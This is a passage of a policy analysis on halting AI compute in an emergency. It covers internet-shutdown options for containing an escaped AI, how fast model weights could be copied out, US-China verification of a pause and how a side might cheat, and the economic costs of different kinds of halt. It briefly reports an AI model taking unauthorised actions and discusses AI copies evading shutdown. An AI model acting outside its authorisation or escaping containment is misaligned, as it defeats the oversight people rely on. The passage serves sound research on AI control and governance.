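Vermeer considered three ways to shut down the internet. One is to make the largest international networks withdraw their route announcements. If they all did so at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of the companies that run these networks are outside the United States, nobody publishes a full list of them, and monitoring systems would probably trigger an automatic reversal.

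The second target is the domain name system, which converts website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of the system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If those servers were shut down, stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown might disrupt people's lives much more than the AI's operation.

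The last option is to disconnect cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to find and delete every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

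National shutdowns have these problems to a lesser degree, because a government needs to control only the operators on its own territory. It could still cut its country off to keep copies out, but this would do great damage and would work only if no copies had already arrived.

Vermeer's scenario is deliberately extreme. He assumes a system that can survive without human maintainers, and one of his main objections to the routing and domain-name shutdowns is that a clever enough AI might find a way around them. Nobody knows how likely that is. A system that needed a 500-gigabyte server for every copy could hide on far fewer machines than one that fitted on a laptop. Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though he says they would likely be better where officials can identify specific targets.

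He concludes that governments should agree on plans before a crisis, and above all prevent one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice, based on a RAND exercise. Participants playing senior American security officials wanted incompatible responses to a global cyberattack depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread that widely.

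There may be very little time to act before a model spreads. A one-terabyte weights file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, while Anthropic took more than four and a half hours to withdraw Claude Fable 5 after receiving its order. Developers could gain time by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that store the weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying the same file would take more than nine days.

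### What the United States and China would need to see

If only the United States or China stopped, the other could keep training more capable models, so each would want proof that the other had stopped. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Either government could use the channel to explain a sudden power-down or ask the other to act on a dangerous model, but neither agreement requires a halt.

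*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains the most relevant proposal, a hypothetical pause from 2035 to 2040. Both sides would declare their compute and open their research to scrutiny. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters. The table sets out what each government would need to know and how the other might cheat.

| What a government needs to know | Possible evidence | How the other side might cheat |
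|---|---|---|
| Has the other country declared all its chips? | Factory, shipping and customs records | Smuggling and false paperwork |
| Are the declared chips really there? | Visits to count them and check that they work | Dummy servers, or moving chips between visits |
| Does it have hidden data centres? | Satellite images, electricity use, intelligence | Many small sites, or one disguised as a factory |
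| What are the declared chips computing? | Inspectors on site, job records, limits on links between chips | Disguising training as permitted work |
| Is it secretly developing better methods? | Access to laboratories and researchers | Small experiments on undeclared chips |

A power-down would be much easier to verify than a ban on training that let inference continue, but both governments would be more reluctant to accept it because it would also shut off services people use.

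*Agreements Have a Clock* shows why a pause could become harder to monitor over time. Chip factories keep working while model development stops, so a country that cheats later has more compute to do it with. In one example, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the frozen frontier, but only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12 divided by 4.4).

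The main reason to think an agreement is achievable is the size of the largest training runs. A secret frontier run would need a great many advanced chips and a lot of power in one place, and only dozens of factories make those chips. Outside researchers found signs of chip smuggling through Malaysia in trade data, and intelligence agencies can see much more. Inspectors would only need to find violations large enough to matter, and early enough to respond, so they would not have to find every gaming computer. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit nuclear weapons while they were enemies.

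Sceptics can point out that nobody knows within a factor of five how many chips smugglers have taken to China, despite years of American efforts to stop them. Even a count that was 97% complete would not be very reassuring if the missing chips were enough for a competitive lab. Inspectors would also learn commercial and military secrets that the American and Chinese governments would want to protect. As researchers find ways to train good models with less computing, the smallest dangerous cluster will shrink and become easier to hide. The two countries might also disagree about which would lose more from stopping.

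*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that an agreement between two equally capable countries can hold only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If a lead of a few weeks were enough, monthly inspections would detect the cheating too late.

On this evidence, a verified halt to the largest training runs looks feasible if both governments want it and start with a reliable count of their chips. A ban on all AI compute does not look feasible, because China has failed for more than five years to eliminate cryptocurrency mining within its own borders. Other countries with many chips would also have to join, or developers could move there. Any agreement would probably also need to limit the production of new chips, or inspectors would have more chips to find each year and less time to find them.

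## What would halting AI compute cost?

Halting training and halting inference would have very different costs. When a training run stops, the developer loses little finished work, but it still pays for the chips and gets its next model later. When inference stops, the developer loses sales at once, and its customers lose whatever they were getting from the model. On rough assumptions, stopping both would cost $1 billion to $6 billion a day, and most of the uncertainty is about how much customers would lose.

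### What a stopped training run loses

Large training runs have to survive interruptions because the hardware fails often. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). After a failure, engineers restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's complete state. It contains the weights, the optimiser's record of how it has been adjusting them, and the state of the random number generators, so training can continue almost exactly where it left off.

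An unexpected failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, and the work done since the last checkpoint must be repeated. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure in the Llama 3 run meant repeating 4,096 chip-hours of work. That work would cost about $11,000 at $2.74 per chip-hour, the October 2026 figure from an index of actual rentals in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). *Checkmate* puts the cost of repeated work over the whole run at up to $15 million, but assumes a price of almost $9 per chip-hour.

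Engineers choose the interval by weighing the time spent saving against the work they expect to lose. A standard formula is:

best interval = √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between failures)

If saving takes 30 seconds and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 13 minutes. Larger clusters fail more often, so it makes sense to save more often, which also reduces the work lost if an order to stop comes unexpectedly.

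With a few minutes' warning, engineers can save a run's progress before stopping it and lose almost nothing. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 chips, found that 23 abnormal stops erased an average of 0.98 hours of training each. When operators stopped a run shortly after saving a checkpoint, they lost only three to six minutes. Restarting also takes time, because the chips have to reconnect to one another. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a figure of 1,000 seconds for 2,048 chips, and larger clusters take longer.

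### What idle chips cost

Rent is a reasonable measure of what an idle chip costs, since it is what somebody would have paid to use it. An H100 costs $66 a day at $2.74 an hour, or $85 a day at $3.53, the median advertised price in October. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, would therefore cost roughly $100 million to $130 million a day to leave idle. Switching the chips off would save very little, because electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour accounts for about eight cents of the hourly rent, before cooling.

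These figures may be too low for newer hardware. Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A B200 does a little over twice the work of an H100, so the equivalent of one H100 costs about $4 an hour.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, or about $54 million a day, and only $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Its revenue was $16.3 billion. Halting training would have idled about four-fifths of this computing, measured by spending, without interrupting any sales, while halting inference would have idled the other fifth and stopped nearly all the revenue.

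A long halt to inference could bankrupt a developer. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and owes much of that whether or not it uses the chips, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. A government order might excuse some of these payments, depending on the contracts, but the cloud companies would then bear the loss.

A training halt also delays better models and any benefits they would bring to medicine, science or business. Nobody can reliably put a monetary value on that delay or on the harm a halt might prevent, so the estimate below includes neither.

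### Who loses when inference stops

When a company stops providing inference, much of the loss falls on people outside the company, as it does when an internet connection is cut. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 annually rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

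Accidental outages provide some evidence of the cost, mostly for short interruptions. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT for 34 minutes and was followed by more errors, and that some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to the other companies that use it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, rents chips from SpaceX, but nobody has confirmed that the three failures had a common cause.

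Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that such overlaps are unusual. Normally, someone who loses one chatbot can open another, as was possible on 25 November, when ChatGPT had problems for 4 hours and 24 minutes (IsAIDownNow, *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026*, 2026). The service failed for only some users during that outage. People can also postpone a few hours' work, so multiplying the effect of a short outage by 30 would be a poor way to estimate the effect of a month without AI.

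The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June lasted much longer, but customers could fall back on older Claude models. Anthropic's revenue was 47% higher in the third quarter than in the second, so the suspension can't have done serious lasting damage to sales. This is weak evidence about the effect of withdrawing an established model, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers had hardly had time to depend on it.

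### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes caused fires and cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage, according to Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026). 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that about 60 Amazon cloud services went down in the region.

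Amazon groups its data centres into zones that are meant to back one another up. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so many backup plans failed. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists outages at three large banks, two payment platforms and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app with millions of users. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, but some banks, government agencies and healthcare providers could not, because the law required them to keep their data in the country.

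How long the disruption lasted is less clear. An unsigned summary, *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026), says services were still disrupted on 11 March. Later that month the conflict disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*.

All the documented harm from the strikes came from the loss of ordinary services hosted in the same buildings as AI. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected it, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The strikes are therefore good evidence of what happens if a government cuts the power to a data centre that runs both AI and ordinary services, but almost no evidence of how much harm losing AI would do. Cutting the power to a site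 that runs only AI would do much less collateral damage.

Christian describes the disruption as partly global, whereas Chan calls it localised and limited. Chan's account fits the known cases better, since every affected company that Christian names operates in the Gulf. Chan also contrasts the strikes with earlier software faults at Amazon that caused outages around the world. An order to halt AI compute that is carried out through shared software could likewise do more unintended damage than switching off one building.

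### A rough estimate for one day and thirty days

The estimate below is for a worldwide halt to all AI compute. It has three parts.

**Developer revenue.** Anthropic's revenue averaged $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. By the end of October it had reached an annual rate of $81 billion, or $222 million a day, though that figure extrapolates from a single strong month. OpenAI's revenue is about $137 million a day. These figures exclude other developers' AI revenue.

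**Idle chips.** The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled during 2025, so about ten million of those were new. If additions grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, the total is now about 40 million. The cost estimate uses 15 to 40 million H100 equivalents and the two H100 rents from October.

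**Users' lost output.** OpenAI alone has around one billion users. Suppose that one billion people each lose 5 to 30 minutes of work a day, worth $10 an hour. These are guesses. Over thirty days, people adapt and halve their losses in the low case but don't adapt in the high case.

| | One day | Thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| Developer revenue | $0.32bn to $0.36bn | $10bn to $11bn |
| Idle chips | $1.0bn to $3.4bn | $30bn to $102bn |
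| Users' lost output | $0.8bn to $5.0bn | $12bn to $150bn |

Adding the rows would count some losses twice. Developers' lost revenue is money their customers would keep, and part of that revenue pays for the chips. A better total is users' lost output plus the cost of idle chips previously used for research and training, because that work has no users yet.

Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers were using the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training that year, and about 80% of Anthropic's computing spending went to those uses in early 2026. Applying those shares to all five developers gives a cost of $0.2 billion to $0.4 billion a day, or up to $1.1 billion if their computing has since grown as fast as the world total. The combined cost is about $1 billion to $6 billion a day. By West's 2016 method,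 a nationwide US internet shutdown would cause a direct loss of $3 billion a day.

The time each user loses affects the estimate far more than any other input. Raising it from five minutes to 30 adds about $4.2 billion a day to the combined cost, while going from the lowest to the highest figure for idle research and training chips adds about $0.9 billion. The true figure could also lie outside the range. Many people use chatbots for amusement and would lose no output, while a company that has handed its customer service to AI agents might be unable to operate. The estimate also omits the advertising and search features that run on AI chips.

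### Three ways to design a halt

A government could halt all AI compute, withdraw only the newest models, or stop training and leave inference running. The cost of withdrawing the newest models depends on how well older models do the same work. If older models are 80% as useful, as assumed in the table, users lose a fifth of the output they would lose in a complete halt.

| Design | Rough cost per day | Who bears most of it | What it leaves running |
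|---|---|---|---|
| Everything off | $1bn to $6bn | Users | Nothing, if everyone obeys |
| Newest models off, older ones as fallback | $0.2bn to $1bn | Users who need the best models | Training, and older models |
| Training off, inference on | $0.2bn to $1.1bn | Developers, cloud companies and investors | All finished models |

Stopping all AI compute would be very hard to sustain for months. People would notice on the first day, and unlike Amazon's customers in the Gulf, they could not move their work to another region. An emergency stop lasting hours or days is more plausible.

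Withdrawing only the newest models is much less disruptive, and businesses can prepare for it. An entrepreneur quoted in McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) advises companies to write a second model into their contracts. But if training continues, developers will have better and better models that they can use internally but not sell, so the pressure to lift the restriction will grow. Withdrawing models also does nothing about dangers that arise during training.

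A training halt could probably last longest because the public would lose nothing it already has. Developers could also use many of the idle chips to serve more customers, which would bring the cost below the figure in the table. The halt would have to cover experiments as well as final training runs. According to Epoch AI, experiments and other research used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

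The opposition would be small but very well funded, and it is growing. Anthropic's planned share sale would value it at roughly $900 billion to $1 trillion, and Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes, so a long pause would also hurt ordinary shareholders and pension funds. Investors already have to consider the risk of government orders. After the June suspension, the forecasting company FutureSearch cut its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value after the sale from $750 billion to $627 billion, though its central estimate rose for unrelated reasons. Anthropic warned investors that similar restrictions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

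A short pause is bearable. Axios reported in early September that Anthropic had paused some of its training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and the company still had record sales that quarter.

### What exemptions would do

Any halt to inference would bring requests to exempt hospitals, security services and operators of power, water and payment systems. The case for exempting hospitals is strong, because people could die. But the government could not power down a building that hosted both exempt and non-exempt services. It would have to rely on the developer or cloud provider to cut off only the non-exempt customers, which is harder for an inspector to check than a power-down.

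The effect of an exemption also depends on the danger that prompted the halt. If the danger is criminals misusing a model, letting hospitals keep it does little harm. If the model itself is acting dangerously, exempting security services and power companies would leave it running where it could do the most damage. Rival governments would be especially suspicious of an exemption for security services, since they could not expect to inspect the computers.

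Even small exemptions can leave enough chips running to train AI models. One percent of 40 million chips is 400,000, about 24 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. However, chips scattered among thousands of hospitals would be of little use for training.

A government could reduce the problem by exempting particular finished models on particular machines rather than whole organisations. For example, a hospital could run an older model on its own server, with no connection to a large data centre. It would need to install and test the server before the emergency, as it does with a backup generator.
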